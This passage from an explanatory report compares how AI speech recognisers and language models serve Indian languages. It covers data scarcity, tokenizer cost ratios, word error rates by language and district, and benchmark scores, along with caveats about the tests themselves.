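| Marathi | 1.54 billion | 83.0 million | 19 |
| Telugu | 0.89 billion | 81.1 million | 11 |
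| Odia | 0.33 billion | 37.5 million | 9 |

Malayalam has nearly three times as many words per speaker as Telugu. Kerala, where most Malayalam speakers live, has long had one of the highest literacy rates in India, which fits the idea that schooling produces text. But literacy alone does not explain the counts. Icelandic has only about 400,000 speakers but 1.70 billion words in FineWeb2, more than Marathi. Icelanders go to school, deal with the government and read the news in Icelandic, while educated Marathi speakers do much of their writing in English.

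### Small languages and neglected ones

Transcribed speech is scarcer than text, because somebody has to type out every recording. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 public datasets into 30,565 hours of transcribed speech to train a speech recogniser for 65 Indian languages and dialects. Thirteen languages have over 1,000 hours each and supply 76% of the total, while 24 have less than one hour each. The 41 languages with the least speech together have at most about 2% of the total.

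A language can have few hours of recorded speech because it has few speakers, or because it has many speakers but few recordings. Comparing hours with the number of speakers helps distinguish these cases. For Hindi, the table counts only people who answered "Hindi" in the census, since the census's Hindi total also includes several of the other languages. Pulikodan and colleagues give only a range of hours for most of the smaller languages. Their lists of languages with ten hours or more do not include Bhili or Gondi.

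| Language | Transcribed hours | Speakers, 2011 | Hours per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | 100 to 1,000 | 25,000 | At least 4,000 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 1,405 | 16.2 million | 87 |
| Maithili | 1,048 | 13.6 million | 77 |
| Bhojpuri | 1,247 | 50.6 million | 25 |
| Mizo | 10 to 100 | 0.8 million | 12 to 120 |
| Hindi | 3,615 | 322.2 million | 11 |
| Rajasthani | 10 to 100 | 25.8 million | Under 4 |
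| Gondi | Under 10, if any | 3.0 million | Under 4 |
| Bhili | Under 10, if any | 10.4 million | Under 1 |

Mizo has few speakers, but at least as many hours of transcribed speech per speaker as Hindi. Bhili is neglected, with over 400 times as many speakers as Sanskrit but less than a tenth of the transcribed speech. Hours per speaker measure neglect, but total hours matter more for a recogniser's accuracy, because a network needs roughly as many examples to learn a language with one million speakers as one with a hundred million.

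Official status explains how much transcribed speech a language has less well than it explains how much web text it has. Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi and Magahi are not scheduled languages, yet each has more transcribed speech than Gujarati, Odia or Punjabi, probably because recording projects have paid people to speak them. RESPIN, one of the corpora that Pulikodan and colleagues used, contains over 10,000 hours of people reading aloud in dialects of nine languages. A funder can increase the amount of recorded speech in a language within a few years, but the amount of web text depends on decades of schooling.

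Education South Asia's statement that non-scheduled languages have no data is now out of date. *VAANI* (2026) describes recordings in 105 languages from 165 districts, including many Tibeto-Burman and Austroasiatic languages that had never had an open speech collection of this size. In most districts the project recorded about 200 hours of speech but transcribed only 5% to 10% of it. The 2,043 transcribed hours are spread almost evenly across districts but are still skewed towards mainstream languages.

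The SraVaani total is incomplete. The team left out Urdu, which has over 50 million speakers in India, and the total doesn't include recordings that companies hold but do not publish. The team also removed transcripts that mix languages or scripts. This makes training simpler, but it removes examples of the way many Indians talk, such as Hindi sentences with English words.

### How a tokenizer splits Indian scripts

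Scarce text also means that a language takes more computation to process. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which come from a fixed list called the language model's vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) describes. This method starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter in Devanagari, Tamil or Odia script takes three.

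A program searches a large sample of text for the most frequent pair of neighbouring units and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then treats the pair as a single unit, counts again and adds the next most frequent pair. It stops when the vocabulary is full, often at between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, the program joins "t" and "h" early, then joins "th" and "e", and common English words get their own tokens sooner than Hindi words do. If a script is very rare in the sample, the program may never join even the three bytes of one letter, and then every letter takes three tokens.

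The tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, none of them in Odia script. It splits a 37-character sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens, while Shravan's tokenizer, with a vocabulary of the same size, splits it into 21.

A common measure is tokens per word, the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Shravan counted 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.64 in Hindi, 3.15 in Tamil and 6.79 in Odia. The measure is misleading for comparing languages, however, because a single Tamil word can express what takes several words in English. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, instead compared the same content in each language, using 2,009 professionally translated sentences:

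token ratio = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English version

By this measure, Tamil needs 1.98 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which splits text the same way as GPT-OSS-120B's. Comparing tokens per word would overstate the ratio as 2.6. For Hindi, it would understate the ratio as 1.34 instead of 1.57, because Hindi uses more words than English for the same content.

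| Token ratio to English | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 and V4 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bhojpuri | 4.69 | 1.77 | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer greatly reduced the ratio for Hindi and Tamil but made Santali slightly worse. Sarvam, an Indian company, designed its tokenizer's vocabulary with Indian scripts in mind, and its results are by far the most even. Other measurements of the OpenAI tokenizer agree fairly well. Serval (2026) found a ratio of 1.61 for Hindi news in *The Invisible Language Tax*. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 1.56 for Bengali, compared with the 1.72 that Arimbur and colleagues found.

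Google and Anthropic do not publish the tokenizers of their main models, so there is less evidence on these. Serval found a ratio of 1.34 for Hindi on Google's open model Gemma 3, which shares its tokenizer with Gemini 2.0. *M-GATE* (2026), a comparison across many languages, found Google's tokenizer the most even, with a ratio of 3.4 or less for every script tested. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and 4.8 also had low ratios, but partly because they use more tokens than other models even in English.

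### What one message costs

Suppose a farmer asks a question that would take 100 tokens in English and gets an answer that would take 300. The price is:

price = token ratio × (100 × input price + 300 × output price)

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September 2026 as its most capable model, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. In English the exchange costs 1.6 US cents, or about 1.51 rupees at the November 2026 exchange rate. The model can take in up to 1,050,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. OpenAI does not say which tokenizer the model uses. If it is still the one from GPT-4o and GPT-5, the figures are:

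| Language | Price of the exchange | Content that fits in the window, in English words |
|---|---|---|
| English | ₹1.51 | 860,000 |
| Hindi | ₹2.37 | 550,000 |
| Bhojpuri | ₹2.67 | 490,000 |
| Odia | ₹7.57 | 170,000 |
| Santali | ₹20.72 | 63,000 |

The context window is too large to matter for a single question, but both the window and the price bands can matter for long documents. OpenAI doubles the input price when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A document of 60,000 tokens in English costs $0.60 to process. The Odia version has about five times as many tokens (300,000), which puts it over the threshold, so it costs about ten times as much ($6).

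The helpline's operator usually pays these charges, so the farmer may never see them. But the operator may respond by giving shorter answers, using a cheaper model or leaving Santali out. An operator can also switch supplier. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats in Odia would cost about 283,600 rupees a month on GPT-4o and 5,100 on Sarvam 105B. The Sarvam cost is less than a tenth of what GPT-4o would cost in English. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

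Developers could narrow the gap with modest changes to how they build a vocabulary. Serval trained small tokenizers on French and English text, changing only the proportion of French. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when the sample was 25% French. Increasing the share to 75% saved only 2% more French tokens and made English about 4% longer. French and English share an alphabet, so a new script would probably need more room. But Shravan replaced just 2,372 little-used tokens in a trimmed version of OpenAI's vocabulary, mostly with pieces of Indian words, and cut Odia from 6.79 to 4.13 tokens per word with almost no effect on English. However, the trimming removed the tokens for Arabic script, which Urdu uses.

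### Why relatives of Hindi gain from Hindi data

Bhojpuri has very little text, yet it needs fewer tokens than Marathi, Telugu or Tamil on OpenAI's newer tokenizer. It is written in the same script as Hindi and shares many of its words, so it can use the tokens created for Hindi. The network can also reuse what it has learned from Hindi, which researchers call transfer. The word for water is *pani* in both languages, so a model that has learned from Hindi how *pani* sounds, and which words tend to surround it, can apply this to Bhojpuri. The Mizo word is *tui*, and Hindi examples are of little help with it.

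Speech recognition provides a way to test this. Among languages with only one to ten hours of training speech each, SraVaani did clearly better on five relatives of Hindi than on two Tibeto-Burman languages. On short tests, its word error rates were between 31% and 54% for the relatives of Hindi (Angika, Bajjika, Marwari, Khortha and Garhwali) and 68% for the Tibeto-Burman languages, Kokborok and Wancho. Bhojpuri is a poor test because SraVaani had 1,247 hours of it to learn from.

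Garo and Mizo, also Tibeto-Burman, are exceptions, with some of the lowest error rates of all the smaller languages. Their between 10 and 100 hours of training data and well-established spelling in Latin letters are a more likely explanation than transfer from larger related languages, which Pulikodan and colleagues suggest. Garo is related to Bodo, which has over 100 hours in the training data, but so is Kokborok, which seems to have gained little from it. If Garo and Mizo do well because of their own data and spelling, modest amounts of recording could greatly help languages with no large relative.

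### Keyboards, spelling and scripts

Some languages have less usable text than their speakers write. People whose phones lack a convenient keyboard for their script often type in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. The Hindi for "no" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*. A tokenizer may split each version differently, and the model is trained on fewer examples of each.

Typing Indian languages in Latin letters used to save tokens. Arimbur and colleagues found that with GPT-4's tokenizer, Latin text took between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two take about the same number in most languages, and with Sarvam's, the Latin version takes 9% to 37% more in most Indian languages. A tokenizer designed for Indian scripts can therefore be slightly worse for people who don't type in them.

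Unsettled spelling also affects speech recognition. If two transcribers spell the same word differently, the network has to learn both versions. SraVaani does not convert accepted variants to a single form, so a test can count a correctly recognized word as an error if the reference transcript spells it differently.

Competing scripts divide a small supply of text even further. Kashmiri is written in both Arabic and Devanagari script, and the sentences Arimbur and colleagues used include both. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* offers its translated training text in only one native script per language, Arabic for Kashmiri and Devanagari for Sindhi. But the Sindhi test sentences Arimbur and colleagues used are in Arabic script. A developer who trained on the Devanagari text and tested on the Arabic sentences could have plenty of Sindhi training text and still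 get poor results.

### From counts to users

Counts are more useful for identifying which languages are likely to be served poorly than for predicting how poorly. Garo and Chakma both have between 10 and 100 hours of transcribed speech, but SraVaani makes more than five times as many errors in Chakma as in Garo, even though Chakma is more closely related to Hindi. The token ratio is even less direct, because it measures the cost of an answer, not whether it is correct.

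A count for a whole language also doesn't show who produced the data. The total of 3,615 hours for Hindi would be the same whether most of it came from students reading aloud in quiet rooms or from labourers talking beside a road.

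## Tests of speech recognition by language and district

Counts of recordings suggest which languages a speech recogniser will handle badly. To measure how badly, researchers run it on new speech and count its mistakes. Many tests use sentences read aloud in a quiet room, which are easier to transcribe than a phone call. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe got 18.6% of Tamil words wrong on FLEURS, a public test of such sentences, and 64.2% wrong in phone conversations.

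The conversations come from a newer test, which Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Voice of India*. Its makers are AI4Bharat, which is part of the engineering institute IIT Madras, and Josh Talks, an Indian online platform with millions of users.

### How Voice of India works

Josh Talks recruited speakers from its users, checked that they knew the language and paid them. The speakers talked in pairs about everyday subjects such as travel, farming and health, with follow-up questions to keep them going. Many used cheap smartphones on weak connections. The finished test has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages. Thirteen are scheduled languages, and the other two are Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi.

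The researchers grouped districts with similar speech into 139 clusters and drew recordings from each cluster in proportion to its population, so that a few big cities would not dominate. Within each cluster they favoured recordings with unusual words, which makes the test harder than ordinary conversation, and discarded those with very poor sound, which makes it easier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 13.4% of words wrong in the clearest quarter of the remaining recordings and 23.4% in the noisiest. The sample leaves out anyone who could not use an online recording platform, which probably includes many people who cannot read.

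Software drafted the transcripts, and native speakers corrected them over several rounds. The scoring accepts more than one valid spelling of a word. For Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, the drafts came from IndicConformer, AI4Bharat's own open recogniser, which was also one of the 14 systems in the test. IndicConformer came first or second in all four languages and in none of the other eleven. It had fewer rivals in some of the four, and it may also have had a small advantage because people who correct a draft tend to leave acceptable wording alone.

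### Error rates by language

| Word error rate, April 2026 | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 33.9% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 44.9% |
| Urdu | 7.0% | 9.1% | 8.1% | 35.4% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 64.2% |
| Malayalam | 18.9% | 21.7% | 26.0% | 97.0% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.6% | 17.2% | 31.6% | 45.2% |
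| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 35.4% | 49.0% |
| Maithili | 24.8% | 25.6% | 24.7% | 60.4% |

Sarvam Audio was the best system overall, but it made about four times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi, and five times as many in Maithili. Bhogale and colleagues use an error rate of 20% as a rough limit for practical use. Sarvam Audio exceeded this limit only in Bhojpuri and Maithili, while GPT-4o Transcribe exceeded it in all 15 languages. Maithili's status as a scheduled language has not been enough to bring its speakers accurate software.

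Comparisons with Malayalam need more care because the word error rate penalises languages that join short words into long ones, as Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCRIBE*. One wrong syllable can create an error in a Malayalam word that would be three or four words in Hindi, so part of the gap between the two languages comes from the measure. Bhojpuri and Maithili build words much as Hindi does, so their gaps with Hindi are easier to trust.

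When a system had no setting for Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi, the researchers used its Hindi setting, because the census counts both under Hindi. The census treats Maithili as a separate language, so the six of the 14 systems without a Maithili setting got no score for it. An average over the languages each system supports would therefore penalize a company for poor results in Bhojpuri but not for offering no service in Maithili.

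IndicConformer's results show how much having a setting for a language can matter. The model supports the 22 scheduled languages, which include Maithili but not Bhojpuri. It did much better in Maithili than in Bhojpuri, even allowing for some help from the drafts, while Sarvam Audio and Gemini 3 Pro both did worse in Maithili.

Speech recognition software geared to Hindi tends to mistake other words for Hindi ones. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) gives an example in which software from ElevenLabs, an American company, turned a Bhojpuri speaker's "Maithili" and the next word into *main isliye kah raha hoon*, Hindi for "that is why I am saying". When people said their language was Chhattisgarhi, Microsoft's software wrote "36", because *chhattis* is Hindi for thirty-six.

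### Districts and migrants

An average for a whole language can also hide differences between places. Bhogale and colleagues averaged the error rates of four systems in each district, and the averages ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to about 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Rates were mostly below 10% across the Hindi belt, including Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh, but high in Kerala, in inland Karnataka and in northern Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri.

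These differences do not match levels of poverty. Kerala is richer and has better schools than Uttar Pradesh or Madhya Pradesh, yet speech recognition makes far more errors for its residents. Northern Bihar is the only area on the list that is both very poor and badly served. An auditor who used district error rates as a guide to class would misclassify many prosperous Malayalam speakers as disadvantaged and many poor Hindi speakers as privileged.

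Figures for individual districts are also uncertain. The 390 Bhojpuri speakers come from 99 districts, or about four per district, compared with about 14 per district for Hindi. *Building Voice of India* reports error rates of 44% for Chhapra and 38.5% for Gorakhpur, two Bhojpuri-speaking districts, but describes its district figures as illustrative. The research paper mentions neither district, and its 44% figure is for Mannarakkat.

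The results for Hindi are firmer, and they suggest that being from Gorakhpur does not itself raise the error rate. When people from Gorakhpur spoke Hindi, ElevenLabs got 5.8% of words wrong, almost the same as its 5.9% average for all Hindi speakers. Its error rate in Bhojpuri was 17.6%. Bhojpuri speakers who can switch to Hindi on the phone may therefore avoid most of the extra errors. Those who cannot switch comfortably are likely to have had less schooling, but Voice of India does not test this.

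ElevenLabs' error rate for Hindi also varied, from 2.4% to 12.1% across 238 districts. Some of this range is chance, because a district needed only 20 recordings, or about two and a half minutes of speech, to be included. ElevenLabs' weakness around Sonipat, in Haryana, is less likely to be chance. It got 9.5% of words wrong there, while Sarvam's Saaras v3 got 5.7% wrong on the same recordings, and five other districts nearby had similar gaps. People in this area speak Haryanvi, which the census counts under Hindi.

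The software's error rate was 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points lower for women's speech than for men's, although women are less likely to own a phone. Differences between income groups were small.

Even the leading systems had error rates of 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi-speaking migrants in Tamil Nadu, more than three times the best system's average for Chhattisgarhi. These migrants may mix in Tamil words or call from noisier places. Their location cannot by itself cause errors, because a recogniser works only from the sound. The result could also be an accident of sampling, since the test has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers in 67 districts, and few of them can have been living in Tamil Nadu. If larger samples confirm it, migrant workers may be among the worst-served callers in the country, whatever the average for their language.

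### Results since April

In August 2026 Josh Talks published newer figures in *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* Indic Transcribe Core was now the best system.

| Word error rate, August 2026 | Indic Transcribe Core | Saaras v3 | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 13.6% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
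| Bhojpuri | 13.3% | 17.9% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Maithili | 11.3% | 14.2% | 20.3% | 15.4% |

The lowest error rate in Maithili fell from 24.7% in April to 11.3% in August, but not all of this is progress. Systems listed in both tables also scored better in August, and Josh Talks gives no reason. IndicConformer's rate, for example, fell from 24.7% to 15.4%. Developers can download IndicConformer and run it unchanged, so its lower rate more likely reflects a change in the recordings or the scoring than a sudden improvement in the software.

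Comparing systems within the August table avoids this problem. Indic Transcribe Core made 44% fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro in Maithili and 13% fewer in Bhojpuri. But it still made almost four times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi. The Hindi error rate has fallen along with the others, so the ratio has hardly changed.

Indic Transcribe Core also has a tie to the test, because AI4Bharat helped to make both. Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, developed the system with NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models*. Josh Talks says it keeps the main test recordings private from every developer, but results from an outside group would still be more persuasive.

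Even in Hindi, systems do not achieve low error rates on every kind of speech. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 1,062 people from 102 districts, who described pictures in the language they spoke at home. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got between 12.3% and 19.0% of words wrong, depending on how the researchers treated alternative transcripts. Some of these "errors" are matters of opinion, since human transcribers disagreed on 10% to 13% of words. But even under the most lenient scoring, IndicConformer's error rate was 13.1%, about twice its August rate for Hindi in Voice of India.

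Gnani AI says it trained its Prisma v2.5 model on 14 million hours of its own recordings in 12 languages, and that the model is more accurate on Indian speech than Sarvam's and ElevenLabs's (Business Today, *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5, claims better accuracy than Sarvam, ElevenLabs*, 2026). Chariot, another Indian company, says its model beat every rival it tested on the ten most spoken Indian languages (Odisha Diary, *Homegrown AI lab Chariot's new speech model outperforms Google*, 2026). Meta's new recogniser supports five Indian languages (Prokerala, *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages*, 2026). Bhojpuri is among the ten largest by number of speakers, but a company that takes its list from the census will leave it out.

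### Languages that other systems do not support

Voice of India covers no tribal languages, and the main evidence on them comes from the August 2026 tests of SraVaani, the recogniser for 65 languages and dialects. Pulikodan and colleagues compared it with Gemini 3 Flash, Saaras v3 and IndicConformer. SraVaani covers 44 languages and dialects that none of the other three officially supports. The researchers ran those three on them anyway, and report results for the 32 with at least six minutes of test speech. SraVaani's median word error rate was about 51%.

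| Language or dialect | Test speech | SraVaani | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garo | 64 minutes | 9.5% | 69.4% | 106.2% |
| Mizo | 21 minutes | 25.3% | 39.2% | 97.1% |
| Bhojpuri | 125 minutes | 34.8% | 45.0% | 49.2% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 89 minutes | 40.3% | 52.2% | 56.1% |
| Sadri | 13 minutes | 58.8% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Tulu | 7 minutes | 57.3% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Nyishi | 8 minutes | 93.9% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

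SraVaani had the lowest error rate in 30 of the 32, but the comparison favours it because the test speech comes from Vaani, a collection that also supplied much of SraVaani's training speech. The researchers kept the two sets of recordings separate, but the same project made both in the same way. They acknowledge that results on independent recordings could differ.

The tests are also small, with less than half an hour of speech for 23 of the 32 languages, so a few unusual speakers could change the result considerably. Garo has over an hour, but its 9.5% error rate is still weak evidence that SraVaani recognises Garo better than Hindi, where it averaged 14.0% with far more training speech. The Garo recordings may be easier to recognise.

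Error rates for the same model and language can vary widely between tests. Gemini 3 Flash got 45.0% of Bhojpuri words wrong in SraVaani's tests, but only 22.6% in Voice of India's April results. SraVaani's tests count valid alternative spellings as errors, and Gemini received no hint about which language to expect. The recordings also differ. The difference between a Hindi figure from one test and a Nyishi figure from the other is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap between the languages.

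There is almost no evidence for some of the largest tribal languages. Bhili and Gondi are not among the 32. Pulikodan and colleagues list Santali separately because it is a scheduled language, and report an error rate of 57.3% on seven minutes of speech. The studies of schooling found some of the clearest links between language and disadvantage among the Scheduled Tribes, so the tests are weakest where bad service would be most likely to harm poor people.

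### What the errors do to a request

Suppose a parent phones a health line and says a sentence of 20 words. The software would make one mistake at an error rate of 5%, which was roughly the best system's rate in Hindi in April. It would make five at 25%, roughly the best rate in Maithili at that time, and ten at 50%, roughly SraVaani's median for the 32 smaller languages.

| Errors | What the software writes |
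|---|---|
| None | My daughter is two years old and has had fever for three days but she is not drinking water now |
| 5%, harmless | My daughter is two years old and has had fever for three days but she is not drinking water |
| 5%, harmful | My daughter is two years old and has had fever for three days but she is drinking water now |
| 25% | My daughter is ten years old and has a fever for three days but she is drinking water in town |
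| 50% | My doctor is to hear all and has had favour for the day but she is in a drinking water town |

A nurse needs about five of these words to judge how urgent the call is: "two", "fever", "three", "not" and "drinking". If each word had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all five came through would be:

chance = (1 − error rate)⁵

By this calculation, the nurse loses nothing important in 77% of calls at an error rate of 5%, 24% at 25% and 3% at 50%. The error rate in Maithili is five times the rate in Hindi, but the share of calls in which the nurse loses something important is a little over three times as high, at 76% compared with 23%.

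Errors cluster in particular calls, so more calls will be transcribed without errors than the formula suggests. Short replies are harder to recognise than long ones because they give the software less context. Amazon's recogniser got 10.5% of words wrong in recordings longer than five seconds and 18.7% in those shorter than two. This is a problem for helplines that ask callers to answer "yes" or "no" or to name their village.

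Speech recognition systems lose negations often enough to matter. Josh Talks checked about 45,000 occurrences of words such as "not" and "no" in eight languages. Microsoft's software got 16.7% of them wrong, and the best system, Sarvam Audio, got 4.9% wrong. In one Hindi recording, a speaker said that people could not give something even a little attention, but in Microsoft's transcript the speaker said that they could.

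A language model that receives the transcript can repair some mistakes. Given the 50% version, it would probably detect that something was wrong and could ask the parent to repeat the question. But the version missing only "not" is an ordinary sentence, so the model would have little reason to ask and might reply that the child can stay at home.

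## Tests of language models in Indian languages

Researchers usually test language models with typed questions, so the scores leave out any errors that a helpline's speech recogniser would add.

The widest recent comparison uses the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released in October 2026 alongside their translated training text. The suite combines existing Indian tests with translations of well-known English ones. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* uses it to compare ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, so Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models are excluded.

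### English against Indian languages

One part of the suite, MILU 1.5, consists of multiple-choice questions from Indian examinations. All ten models scored higher in English than they did on average in Indian languages, but the gap was much smaller for the strongest models.

Another part tests knowledge of short facts about India, such as which body coordinates rural finance. It comes from *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, for which Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) drew 3,471 questions from Indian textbooks and exam guides and used software to translate them into 19 languages. Because every language has the same questions, this part directly measures the gap between languages.

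| Score out of 100 | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam questions (MILU 1.5) | 88 | 90 | 84 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| Facts about India, in English | 65 | 74 | 59 | 46 |
| Facts about India, in Indian languages | 62 | 66 | 51 | 37 |
| Following every instruction | 85 | 61 | 83 | 45 |
| Translation into Indian languages | 59 | 34 | 82 | 3 |
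| Usefulness in chat | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |

Google's Gemma scored about four points lower on factual questions about India when they were asked in Indian languages, and Sarvam 105B scored eight points lower. The largest drop was for a smaller NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which fell from 53 to 28.

The best models' scores on a set of school mathematics competition problems vary by no more than about three points across twelve Indian languages. Much of such a problem is numbers and symbols, which stay the same in translation. Following instructions depends more on the language itself, and three leading models' scores on this task vary by 8.5 to 11.6 points between languages.

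Nemotron 3.5 Super has the best score on the exam questions but one of the weaker scores in chat. A model can pass a multiple-choice exam in Tamil by reading Tamil, without having to write it. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in four languages, models did worse in Tamil and Malayalam than in Hindi and Punjabi when they had to translate, but not consistently worse when they chose from a list of answers. A company that picked a model for its exam scores could end up with a crop insurance helpline that explains the rules badly, even if the model can answer multiple-choice questions about them.

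The chat and translation scores are less certain than the others. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash marked the chat replies, and it may favour the style of Gemma, another Google model. The translation ranking depends on the measure. Sarvam 105B is far ahead in the table, where a model judged the translations, but Gemma is slightly ahead on tests that count the short runs of letters a translation shares with a human one.

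### Following instructions

*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, February 2026) tests instruction-following in more detail, with about 800 prompts in each of 14 scheduled languages. A prompt might ask for a letter in exactly three paragraphs, a list with five bullet points or a reply that avoids a certain word. A program can check these requirements by counting, so nobody has to judge the quality of the writing.

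About half the prompts are translations from an English test. The researchers changed some details to suit India, for example replacing the President of the USA with the Prime Minister of India. To compare languages, they used the 321 translated prompts that annotators had accepted in every language. A model passes a prompt only if it follows all the instructions in it.

| Prompts passed | English | Hindi | Average of 14 languages | Lowest language |
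|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% (Odia) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 80.4% (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 85.0% | 76.1% | 64.8% (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9% | 75.1% | 60.1% | 38.0% (Odia) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1% | 38.0% | 26.1% | 10.0% (Odia) |

The larger models' results in Hindi are close to their results in English. GPT-5 failed 5.0% of prompts in English and 7.2% in Hindi, but its average failure rate across the 14 languages was 11.1%.

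The number in each Gemma name is the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. Smaller models score lower in every language, but scores fall much faster in Odia than in English. Small models are cheap to run, but an operator who chose one to offset the high token cost of Odia would give Odia speakers a much worse service. Most of the improvement from size comes by about 12 to 14 billion adjustable numbers, and larger models add fewer than five points.

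Newer models of the same size also do better. The pass rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was 28 percentage points lower on prompts in Indian languages than on prompts in English. For its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 20 points.

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Jayakumar and colleagues tested the effect of this on the Qwen3 family, which can run with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on raised scores by roughly five to eight points and narrowed the gap with English at nearly every model size, though it hardly helped the smallest model.

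Bharti, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *IndicEval*, found a larger effect with older models and real entrance-exam questions. On questions from the civil service exam, Llama 3 70B scored 67% in English and 40% in Hindi when it answered directly. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, it scored 80% and 69%, which narrowed the gap from 27 points to 11. The Hindi and English questions were not all the same, so the size of the gap is approximate. Reasoning also uses extra tokens, which the operator pays for.

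Even in Hindi, models had the most trouble when a prompt asked for a reply in English. They scored 28 points lower than when the whole prompt was in English, compared with a drop of 11 to 16 points for other kinds of instruction. Sometimes they replied in Hindi anyway. This could affect someone who speaks Hindi but needs a letter in English for a bank or an employer.

### Commercial models and everyday typing

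Results for more recent commercial models cover fewer languages and narrower tasks. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests how well models turn questions into database queries, which a helpline might use to look up the status of a pension claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 50.8% of 500 tasks right in English and an average of 44.3% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. This gap of 6.5 points was close to the 7.0 points for Sarvam 105B, a model from a specialist in Indian languages. Google's older Gemma 3 27B had a gap of 18.6 points.

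Most of these tests use each language's own script, although many people type these languages in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models on Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters. Software scored how close the replies were in meaning to reference answers, with 1 a perfect match. All four models did best in Hindi, with scores from 0.76 to 0.84, and worst in Kannada, with scores from 0.54 to 0.75. Claude and GPT-5.5 scored above 0.73 in all three languages. The paper warns that such scores look acceptable even when the text is not, so they are better for ranking languages than for deciding whether a service is good enough.

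Writing in Latin letters affects some models' scores more than others, depending on how the models were trained. One of NVIDIA's experimental models, trained on Malayalam in its own script, solved 78% of school arithmetic problems in that script but only 30% in Latin letters. A mid-sized Gemma model solved about 63% in either script. A test in Malayalam script alone would have ranked the experimental model first, which would mislead users who type in Latin letters.

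### Faulty questions

A low score in Tamil can mean that a model is bad at Tamil or that the Tamil questions are bad. To catch bad questions in the suite, one language model checked another's translation of each question, with a pass mark of 98 out of 100. About 90% passed at the first attempt. Native speakers then reviewed every translation that still failed after correction and a random fifth of those that had passed.

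The native speakers judged 73.1% of the automatically accepted items valid. The share was 95.9% in Nepali but 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil, though the figures for individual languages may include items that the software rejected. Common faults were untranslated English terms, mistranslations and missing text. The makers corrected the faults that the reviewers found, but nobody reviewed the other four-fifths of the accepted items, and roughly a quarter of those probably still have some fault.

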